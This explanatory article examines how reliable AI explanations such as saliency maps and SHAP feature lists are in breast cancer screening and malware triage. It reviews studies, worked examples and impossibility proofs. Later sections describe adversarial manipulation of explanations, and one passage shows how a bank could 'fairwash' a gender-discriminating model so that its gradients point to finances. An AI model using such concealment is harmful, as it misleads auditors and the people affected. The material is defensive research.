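# How reliable AI explanations are in cancer screening and cyber security

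## How explanations enter cancer screening and security decisions

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes. In breast cancer screening, the input is a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and the classes are "suspicious" and "not suspicious". In cyber security, the input may be a program file and the classes "malicious" and "harmless". Modern classifiers use so many learned numbers and rules that nobody can tell by reading them why a particular mammogram or file was flagged. Developers therefore often add an explanation in the form of an outline or coloured patch on the image, a list of the features that counted most, or a few sentences of text.

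Some models, such as short decision trees, are interpretable by design, which means that people can read the model's own decision steps. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that such models often lack the capacity that medical images require. Deep networks have that capacity, but they need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes afterwards. One common kind, the attribution, gives each part of the input a number for its share in the model's output. An attribution drawn over an image as a heatmap is called a saliency map. Because a separate method produces it, an attribution can misrepresent the model even when the model classifies the patient correctly. How much such an error matters depends on how people use the attribution.

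### One mammogram, from image to biopsy

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through 12 German screening sites. Each woman has four images taken, two views of each breast. Two radiologists, called readers, then interpret the images independently. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study from Norway's programme, describes this double reading as standard in most organised European programmes. In Germany, if either reader finds the case suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss it in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, magnified views or magnetic resonance imaging. Some of these women go on to have a biopsy.

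Out of every 1,000 women in the German study, about 118 cases went to a consensus conference, 42 women came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. So roughly six recalls in seven were false alarms. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, also from the Norwegian programme, lists distress, anxiety and lower attendance at later screening rounds as harms of false alarms.

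In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested Mia, a commercial classifier, on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score exceeds a threshold. With only a score, the reader would have to search all four images again, so the software also draws up to three yellow outlines on each. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, includes a similar display for a 71-year-old woman, with an outline around her tumour and a suspicion score.

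The explanation's first use is thus to show the reader where to look. Products differ in when they show it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit such software into screening, describes one set-up in which both radiologists see an overlay as they read, and others in which radiologists must hold a consensus discussion if the score is high. In the German study, the software raised an alert only after a reader had judged an examination unsuspicious, and only if its own score was very high. The alert suggested a location and prompted the reader to reconsider.

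The explanation's second use is to help the reader decide at that moment whether to accept or overrule the flag. German readers saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, a little under half. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Readers spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations of this kind, compared with 30 seconds on those the software had left unclassified. They evidently treated the alert as a claim to check. But the alert and the marked location appeared together, so it is impossible to tell from the counts how much each influenced readers.

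The Aberdeen study comes closer to doing so because the team recorded why readers decided against recall. Mia flagged for recall 1,345 examinations that two readers, or an arbiter where they disagreed, had already cleared. Panels of two or three senior readers reviewed these with the outlines on screen and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. In the 1,290 cases they dismissed, the most common reason was that there was no notable change from earlier mammograms (53.6%). The second most common was that the outlined region had benign features (30.2%), and in another 7.0% the region contained only calcified blood vessels.

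In more than a third of the dismissals, the readers gave what they saw inside the outline as their reason. That is sensible if the outline marks whatever drove the score, but if it marks something else, readers can dismiss a correct flag. Nobody knows yet whether this happened in Aberdeen. Cancers that surface between screening rounds would reveal it, but the three-year follow-up was not complete when de Vries and colleagues published.

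The location the software marks also gives the follow-up tests a target. A clinician told each woman the Aberdeen panel recalled that the software had found a region that needed further evaluation. By the time of a biopsy, clinicians have new images, so a misplaced outline probably does most of its harm earlier, when readers decide whether to recall a woman.

Developers and hospitals also use explanations to audit the model across many cases. They check whether it responds to tissue or to something incidental, such as a trait of one hospital's images. A model that relies on an incidental clue can be accurate where it was tested but is liable to fail where the clue is missing, a danger Borra and colleagues describe as being "right for the wrong reason."

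An outline on a mammogram may come from an attribution method, or it may itself be a prediction from a model trained on outlines that radiologists drew. Either way, the reader needs to know whether the marked region produced the score.

### One suspicious file, from alert to blocking

Large organisations monitor their computers from a security operations centre. Detection tools raise alerts, and analysts triage them by deciding whether to investigate, block or dismiss each one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff. Tier 1 does the initial triage, Tier 2 investigates and escalates, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work.

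Security analysts face a very different volume of cases from a screening clinic. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of which count as false positives. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. The two figures probably count different things, since an alert can correctly report unusual behaviour unrelated to an attack. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a classifier that catches every real one and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 100 false flags for each true one. Under this load, analysts skim by severity, suppress whole categories of alert and rely too heavily on the tool's severity score, so a short, convincing reason to dismiss an alert is very useful to them.

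When a Windows program arrives as an email attachment, a classifier can examine it without running it. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public dataset for training and testing such classifiers, records features such as the file's size, its entropy (how random its bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted content), the text strings inside it, its digital signature, and 88 kinds of errors and warnings that can occur when software parses the file. The classifier turns these features into a score. A separate method then assigns each feature a share of that score, and the analyst sees the few features with the largest shares.

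*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) describes what a full record for a Windows file in malware triage could contain: its rank in a weekly queue, the decision, the names of the most influential features, the known attacker behaviours that match those features, and a warning if recent files have come to differ from the model's training data. The design shows what designers expect an explanation to do, but the paper offers only a protocol for testing it and no evidence of how well analysts would work with it.

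The feature list, like the outline on a mammogram, shows the analyst where to look. If a section with random-looking bytes (high entropy) tops the list, she opens that section first. The list also helps her accept or overrule the flag. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes dashboards that show an approximate decision path and the important features so that analysts can discard false alarms quickly. An analyst who reads "high entropy" and knows that her company ships compressed installers has a good reason to dismiss the alert. But if the score came from Windows functions that the file uses to write into other programs' memory, she has dismissed a real attack because of a feature that hardly affected the score.

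If the analyst accepts the flag, she still has to choose whether to quarantine the file, cut off a machine, block an address or lock an account. *Cutting the Fuse* examines detectors that trace how processes, files and connections on a computer relate to each other. It finds that they can flag an attack correctly but still give her thousands of unranked items, with no clear indication of which to block. An explanation that ranks these items wrongly could be worse than none, since she might block a harmless component and leave the attacker's way in open.

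*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) describes similar needs. Analysts want explanations to help them triage alerts, justify quarantines, and check before deployment whether a model has learned to recognise malicious behaviour or only quirks of the dataset.

In security, the person who wrote the file being classified may be an opponent, a problem that screening mostly lacks. Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries as a third group with an interest in explanations, alongside the users and designers of a model. An adversary can study explanations to find a model's weak spots, or can target the explanation directly. The second approach produces an altered explanation, one that someone has deliberately changed while the classification stays the same.

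The number of centres that work this way is uncertain. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites earlier studies of practitioners that found low adoption of machine learning in security operations centres. Those studies attributed the low adoption to unreliable alarms and to models that staff could not test adequately.

### How four methods produce an attribution

A gradient map shows how much the score for "suspicious" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It plots the absolute value of the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which one backward pass through the network computes for all pixels. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) notes that such maps are noisy and can miss causes that have already had their full effect. In the paper's example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output stays at 1 once x passes 1, so the derivative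 is zero even though increasing x brought the output to 1.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the network's last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a small grid with a set of pattern detectors at each cell. It weights each detector by how strongly the score responds to it, adds up the weighted activity in each cell, keeps only the positive values and stretches the grid over the image. The result looks cleaner than a gradient map but is coarse. A 7 by 7 grid can point to a part of the breast but can't pick out a single speck of calcium.

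LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the input, each with some parts switched off, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each part's weight in the sum is its attribution.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Imagine adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how far the score moves when feature i joins. The average of those moves is its share:

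φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Practical versions therefore take samples or use the structure of decision trees.

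LIME and SHAP both describe the model near one input with the same kind of formula, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation therefore depends on what "absent" means. A file always has a size, for example, so the method has to substitute another value, which the person setting it up must choose.

### Faithful, plausible and stable

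An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output. It is plausible if it looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. It is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. People often confuse these properties, but a very small model is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a model computes the score 2a + b − 3 and flags any input that scores above 0. An input with a = 2 and b = 0.5 scores 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the model flags it. Setting a to zero lowers the score to −2.5 and removes the flag, while setting b to zero lowers it only to 1.0 and leaves the flag in place. The flag therefore depends on a, and a map that highlights b is unfaithful even if it looks sensible.

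An unfaithful explanation can look sensible. Suppose a model classifies a breast image as cancer because of the brightness of a label that one hospital prints at the edge of its images, and the image also shows a lump. A radiologist would approve of a map that highlights the lump and object to one that highlights the label. But the map that highlights the label is faithful to the model, and it is more useful because it reveals that the model should not be trusted at another hospital. The classification may still be correct, since the woman may well have cancer. When a map looks wrong in an audit, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation, and the map alone cannot show which.

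Researchers usually measure faithfulness by deleting features in this way. Nielsen and colleagues define a high-fidelity method as one that gives high values to the features whose removal greatly reduces the network's performance. The small test above used zero to mean "absent", but that choice must be justified when the features are real.

Judging whether an explanation is plausible requires comparing it with expert knowledge. Alharbi and Syed propose a score for this comparison. They translate a file's top features into a set of known attack techniques and take a second set from the file's reference tags. The score is twice the number of techniques the sets share, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If one set has three techniques, the other has five, and they share two, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Alharbi and Syed note that agreement indicates plausibility, not correctness. They treat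 the link between high scores and correct classifications as a hypothesis, which their protocol is designed to test.

Sarpong and Commey's formal condition for stability is that the distance between two explanations never exceeds a fixed number L times the distance between the two inputs. In the small model, a contributes 2a to the score and b contributes b. Raising a from 2 to 2.1 raises its contribution from 4 to 4.2, and L = 2 is enough for every pair of inputs. A method that always highlights b, whatever the input, is perfectly stable but unfaithful, so a stability test can expose a bad explanation but cannot confirm that an explanation is good. Nielsen and colleagues want the explanation to stay steady while the decision holds, but to change markedly when a tiny malicious edit to the input flips the decision.

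These methods cause few problems on a model this simple. The gradient is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. LIME and SHAP, using zero to represent an absent feature, give 4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. All three methods rank *a* first. Problems start when features interact or correlate, as they do in mammograms and program files.

### The argument under test

Put together, the two pathways suggest an argument about risk:

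1. A flag triggers action.
2. People use the explanation to decide whether and where to act.
3. So a wrong explanation can cause a wrong action although the classification is right.

Records from working cancer screening programmes give good evidence that flags trigger action, and the German study counted cases from alert to diagnosis. An alert at first prompts only a second look, but 204 women in that study were diagnosed with cancer after a reader accepted one. Flags trigger action less reliably in security, because analysts have more alerts than they can investigate and some alerts get no decision at all.

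Experiments and interviews with clinicians and security analysts are needed to show whether they use explanations to make decisions. The reasons noted in Aberdeen suggest that they might. In security there is little evidence. Of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, 58% aimed to assist users of a model, but only 14% tested anything on users, with a median of eight participants. People may instead show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when their own evidence contradicts it. A reader with this bias would accept the flag whatever the outline showed. A wrong explanation would then hardly affect whether she acts, though it could still direct her to the wrong place.

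The claim that unreliable explanations lead to wrong actions needs separate evidence. Mathematical proofs can show that an explanation may change while the classification stays the same. Laboratory tests on medical images and security classifiers can measure how often explanations are unfaithful or unstable, and attack experiments can show whether someone could cause this deliberately. These findings do not establish that anyone will act wrongly, because earlier mammograms, a second reader or a more senior analyst may catch the mistake. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that keeps a correct flag fixed, varies only the explanation, and records what clinicians or analysts do. Records from deployed products are a poor substitute, because a correct flag that was wrongly dismissed comes to light as a cancer years later or as a break-in. Tracing it back to the explanation would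 require a saved copy of the outline or feature list shown at the time.

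## Why an explanation can change while the classification does not

A model with two features might use the larger one as its score, g = max(x₁, x₂), and flag any input that scores above 0.5. It would flag both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), since each scores 1.01. At the first input the gradient is (1, 0), because a tiny increase in x₁ raises the score and a tiny increase in x₂ doesn't change it. At the second input the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs are only about 0.014 apart, but an explanation based on the gradient would credit only x₁ for the first score and only x₂ for the second.

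A real classifier could contain such a step. For example, a breast cancer classifier might score each of the two views of a breast and keep the higher score. If a lump shows up equally well in both views, a little noise determines which view the explanation highlights. In a malware classifier, x₁ might measure how much a file writes into other programs' memory, and x₂ its entropy. Two almost identical files would then get the same flag but different explanations, and an analyst might dismiss only the one whose explanation lists entropy first.

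### How far a gradient can swing

The inputs that score exactly 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at the corner (1.01, 1.01). With more features, the inputs that share a score form a surface. A small step along this surface doesn't change the score, so the gradient, which points in the direction where the score increases fastest, is always perpendicular to the surface. The gradient therefore keeps its direction where the surface is flat, turns as the surface bends, and changes direction abruptly at a corner.

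Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, apply this geometry to deep networks. Many networks consist of units called relus, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The max function is itself a small relu network, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). The equal-score surface of a relu network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To get a finite bound, the team replaces each relu with a rounded version, softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which comes closer to the sharp original as β grows. They then prove that

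‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same score. The explanation h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, so it keeps the features' relative shares but not the gradient's overall size. The left-hand side is the length of the change in h between the two inputs. λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near these inputs (a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a tighter bend has a higher value). d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that this part of the surface is in one piece and that the gradient does not shrink to zero on it.

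In the max example, the sharpest curvature of the rounded model is about 0.7β. With β = 1, the explanation can change by at most 0.7 × 0.014, or about 0.01. The two gradients are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the credit hardly moves. With β = 1,000, which is close to the original corner, the bound is about 10. Two gradients of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so this bound places no limit on the change, and nearly all the credit shifts from one input to the other. Smoothing the kinks is therefore an obvious remedy to try.

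Two images that look the same can still be far apart when distance is measured along the surface, because the path along a crumpled surface may be much longer than the straight line between them. The bound also covers only inputs with equal scores, but an input can keep its flag even if its score changes. In the example, the score could fall from 1.01 to just above 0.5 without removing the flag, which gives anyone who wants to change the explanation more room to do so.

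A high bound permits a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs. To test whether trained networks allow it, Dombrowski and colleagues took pairs of images and a network trained on everyday photographs. For each pair, they searched for a barely visible change to the first image that would give it the second image's saliency map while keeping the output almost the same. In one case, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods. No classification changed, and the median shift in the output was around 0.001. The search follows derivatives of the gradient, which are zero on a ReLU's linear pieces, so the team searched on a softplus copy of the network and then tested the images on the original.

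### Why the score can stay still while the credit moves

In the max example, raising both features by the same amount raises the score without moving the credit. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 and raising x₂ by 0.01, a change in a perpendicular direction, moves all the credit and ends at the same score. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For 1,000 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the gradient map fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal (perpendicular), but give the angles only as a histogram. Their proof covers a simple two-layer network and shows only that the directions are not parallel.

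The angles may be nearly perpendicular simply because images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two directions picked at random among so many are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The finding therefore does not necessarily show a special flaw in networks, but it does mean that a small change aimed at the explanation will usually leave the score almost unchanged. A mammogram has millions of pixels, so it offers far more directions to choose from.

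Having many input features also makes it easier for an attacker to change the gradient. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by Hδ, where δ is the change to the input and H is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues calculate this change for a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the features. Tiny changes to every feature, each in the right direction, add up, so their combined effect grows with the number of features. In this model, however, every feature's gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the score depends on at least two different weighted sums, as it does on x₁ and x₂ in the max example.

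Random noise can change an explanation even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel of 512 photographs up or down by 8 units, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed little, though, so a person looking at them would see much the same picture.

### Unstable explanations can be faithful

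An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful to the model. Both explanations in the max example are correct. At (1.01, 1.00), a small change in x₁ changes the score but a small change in x₂ does not, and at (1.00, 1.01) the reverse is true. Ghorbani and colleagues defend gradient maps on the same ground, arguing that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each input and that this sensitivity differs between inputs.

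Someone who sees that x₁ has all the credit in the map may wrongly infer that the flag would disappear without x₁. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an input, not the effect of removing it. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score only to 1.00, and the flag stays because x₂ then determines the score.

SHAP serves that reader better here. If zero stands for an absent feature, x₁ raises the score by 1.01 when it is added before x₂ and by 0.01 when it is added after, so its share is the average, 0.51. The share of x₂ is 0.50. At the neighbouring input the shares barely change, to 0.50 and 0.51. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. From a baseline of zero, it gives 1.01 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is larger all along the line. At the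 neighbouring input it gives all 1.01 to x₂. Both methods' shares add up to 1.01, so a correct total doesn't show that the division is the one the reader needs.

### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) change the model rather than the input. Their approach relies on the fact that real data fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Almost any random grid of pixels, for example, looks like static, not a breast. Training and testing constrain what a model does with real data, but whoever builds the model can choose how it behaves on all other inputs. Many attribution methods depend on that behaviour, because changing one feature by itself usually produces an input that would never occur.

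In one illustration, a bank decides on loans from an applicant's gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient, which serves as the explanation, is the list of weights for this model, so it reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. The explanation now points to the applicant's finances, even though gender still determines the decisions.

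A man whose income is 1 in the bank's units pays 0.4 in tax and scores 0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = 1.0. A woman with the same finances scores −0.8. If the bank lends to anyone above zero, he gets the loan and she does not. Comparing these two applicants, who could both exist, shows that the bank treats men and women with the same finances differently. A careless removal test would miss this. Setting the man's income to zero while leaving his tax at 0.4 lowers his score to −399.1, whereas setting gender to zero lowers it only to 0.1. This makes finances seem to matter most, but nobody without an income pays that tax.

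Income and tax are collinear, meaning each is a fixed multiple of the other. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that ranking two such features against each other amounts to a coin flip. They verified their proofs with software, which guards against mathematical errors but cannot show that their definitions match how people use rankings.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of the bank's trick. Suppose each input consists of D numbers, but real inputs lie on a smooth surface with only d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. Then for any model and any target explanation, there is a second model that agrees with the first on all real data and whose gradient map is close to the target. This is possible because agreement on real data fixes the gradient only in the d directions along the surface and leaves the other D − d free.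 With all values on a common scale, the mean squared difference between the map and the target is at most d/D. If images with a million pixels varied in 1,000 independent ways, the difference would be at most 0.001.

Researchers widely assume, but have not proved, that real images lie on such a surface. The theorem also does not provide a method for building the second model when the surface is curved. Anders and colleagues therefore trained networks on three sets of small images, penalising differences between the new and original models' outputs, and between the new model's explanation maps and a target map in the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

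The most common form of SHAP has the same weakness because it replaces an absent feature with values from other inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that are always equal in real data. SHAP evaluates the model at points where the two differ, so changing the model at those points can change the SHAP values without affecting any real prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant that avoids impossible inputs by filling in only values compatible with the features present, but it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another.

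A stability test would not detect the bank's trick, because the explanation gives every applicant the same weights. The weights are the correct derivatives of the model, but they mislead because they describe changes that no applicant could make. The trick requires control over the model, so in a hospital or security centre the suspects would be the supplier or someone who had tampered with the software. Someone who can only submit a file or an image would have to alter that input to change the explanation.

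### Limits on whole families of methods

Several proofs limit what even a better attribution method can achieve. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study recourse, which means telling people how to change their input to get the outcome they want. Both a malware author and the developer of a harmless program that a classifier keeps flagging would want this. Recourse matters little in cancer screening, since nobody wants advice on how to change a mammogram so that it is classified as clear.

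In their definition, a person can move the input by at most a distance δ and is satisfied if the gain reaches a threshold τ. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory input whenever there is one within distance δ. It is continuous if it never jumps, which is a weaker requirement than the fixed limit L on how fast an explanation may change. The theorem states that for any δ above zero and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It assumes that satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, that there is some starting output which is unsatisfactory if left unchanged but from which some change would be satisfactory, and that the input space contains a line segment longer than δ.

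The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can change x by at most 1. Only increasing x works when x is above 0.25, and only decreasing it works when x is below −0.25. Between those values, either works. An attribution that shows which way to move x must therefore be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If it changes continuously, it must be zero at some point in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

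The conflict between continuity and recourse sensitivity disappears when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, one in which the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. An explanation that points to the nearest acceptable input then has both properties. The max model meets this condition for someone who wants to remove a flag, because both features must come down to 0.5. From (1.01, 1.00) the nearest unflagged input requires changes of −0.51 and −0.50, and from (1.00, 1.01) it requires −0.50 and −0.51. So this explanation is stable near points where the model's gradient is unstable. If the same model instead approved loans for anyone with either feature above 0.5, the advice would jump from raising x₁ for an applicant at (0.41, 0.40) to raising x₂ for one at (0.40, 0.41). Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several workable directions instead of one.

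*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines how well someone can infer a model's behaviour from an attribution alone, such as whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, roughly, the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, inferences from such attributions can be no better than random guessing.

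Suppose two models each use a single feature x, and both output 0.1 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.8 at the actual input x = 1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 0.7 in both. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.8 and keeps rising past x = 1, while Model B's peaks at 0.9 before x = 1 and is falling when it reaches 0.8. Raising the feature slightly would therefore raise A's score and lower B's. An auditor who sees only the 0.7 can't tell which of these would happen.

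There are ways to avoid this problem. A linear model cannot overshoot, and the plain gradient, which is not a complete method, distinguishes A from B for tiny changes. An auditor who can run the model repeatedly can also change the feature and watch the score, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands. That summary is too broad, because the theorem applies only to complete and linear methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising if a simple attribution fails to capture a very complex model, and presents a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

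Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what a person already knows. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the output, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. Any reduction counts, but gradients are still uninformative if the person knows only that the model is differentiable and its output is bounded, because such a model can have any gradient at one point and do something unrelated very close by. Gradients are informative if the person also knows limits on how steep the gradient is and how fast it changes. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones if there are enough random labels to fit. So a limit on curvature keeps a gradient explanation from changing sharply and also helps make it informative.

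### From a class of models to one trained network

None of these theorems gives the share of a hospital's mammograms on which its classifier's explanation would change abruptly or mislead. Fokkema's theorem shows that a troublesome model exists, and Bilodeau's describes the worst case within a class of models. A trained network may be far from that worst case around the images it receives. Anders's theorem shows that any model has a counterpart that classifies the same way but gives misleading explanations, which is no evidence that a supplier has installed one.

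There are reasons to think the proofs matter in practice. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to contain troublesome inputs, since adding one quadratic feature to a linear model is enough to create them. When an explanation shows the smallest change that would move an input to a preferred class, trouble arises at inputs where two or more changes are equally small. These inputs take up no volume in the input space, but each is surrounded by inputs whose explanations differ sharply from those of close neighbours. How many patients or files are affected depends on the network and the data. Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which their theorem's limits applied to neural networks on real data.

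A model's accuracy does not show whether its explanations are reliable, since two models can agree on every test case and have entirely different gradients. Checking this requires testing the network itself, by making small changes to its inputs and comparing its explanations with how the score changes when realistic features change. If a small change makes the explanation jump, the explanation is unstable at that input, but finding no jump does not prove it stable, because the search may have missed a change that would have caused one.

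## Tests of explanations on medical images

Researchers can check a saliency map against a radiologist's outline of the disease on the image. They can also check it against the model, by scrambling or retraining the model and seeing whether the map changes. A map can do well on one check and badly on the other. Much of the early work used chest radiographs, because large public collections of them came with radiologists' outlines.

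### Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

The simplest comparison is the Pointing Game. The researcher finds the brightest pixel of the map and counts a hit if it falls inside the radiologist's box, usually with a few pixels of tolerance. The score is the share of images with a hit. Random maps would score about the fraction of the image that the box covers, so a score of 0.4 is far above chance for a small tumour but no better than chance for a pneumonia whose box fills 40% of the image.

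Overlap measures consider the whole map, not just its brightest pixel. To calculate intersection over union, the researcher keeps only the pixels above a chosen brightness, then divides the area they share with the outline by the total area that the two cover together. The result depends on the brightness chosen. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the map marks 400 pixels that include all of it, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25, even though the brightest pixel may lie inside the tumour.

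The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) removes that choice by including every cut-off. Each cut-off gives a value for precision, the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and for recall, the share of the outline that those pixels cover. Recall here does not mean calling a woman back after screening. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map again scores about the share of the image that the disease covers.

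Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used AUPRC to test eight kinds of saliency map. They trained classifiers on 10,675 radiographs labelled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, holding back about a tenth of each set for testing. As a high standard, they trained separate networks to reproduce the radiologists' outlines directly. As a low standard, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images into a single mask, which is the same for every patient and involves no model.

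| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax (AUPRC) | Pneumonia (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by integrated gradients, beat the fixed mask on either disease. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two other methods did about as well as the mask, and the remaining four did worse. The mask does well because these diseases tend to appear in similar places across patients. A breast tumour can be almost anywhere in the breast, so a fixed mask would probably be easier to beat on mammograms.

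The networks trained on outlines had an advantage, because the classifiers had learned only from a yes-or-no label for each image. Venkatesh, Mutasa and Moore instead compared maps with radiologists, on X-rays showing fractures, arthritis and surgical hardware. The radiologists averaged an AUPRC of 0.816 against the agreed outlines, while the maps' scores ranged from 0.438 to 0.590.

Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained on outlines whenever the aim is to locate disease. That is sensible advice for a display meant to show a radiologist where to look, but the network's outlines don't explain a separate classifier's score.

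### Changing the model to see whether the map follows

A map that looks the same whatever the model has learned can't explain the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a model's weights (its learned numbers) with random ones and computing the map again. According to the summary of their results in *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), some methods behaved much like edge detectors and gave similar maps even for randomised models. On a mammogram, an edge detector would trace the borders of lumps and dense tissue, so its map could look plausible.

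Arun and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the test on their chest radiograph classifiers. They randomised the layers one at a time, starting at the output, until nothing the model had learned was left. They then measured the structural similarity between the new map and the original, where 1 means identical. A method passed if the two maps were no more alike than maps of two different patients.

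Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both, probably because it takes its regions from the image itself, so the shapes in the map remain even when the model's weights have been randomized.

They also compared how well maps from the trained and randomised models located pneumonia, and the results are more worrying. The trained model's maps were better for four methods, including Grad-CAM and XRAI. There was no clear difference for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient map), and the randomised model's maps were better for two smoothed methods. Guided backpropagation had passed the randomisation test on both diseases, so its pneumonia maps changed when the model lost everything it had learned, but they were not clearly worse at locating the pneumonia.

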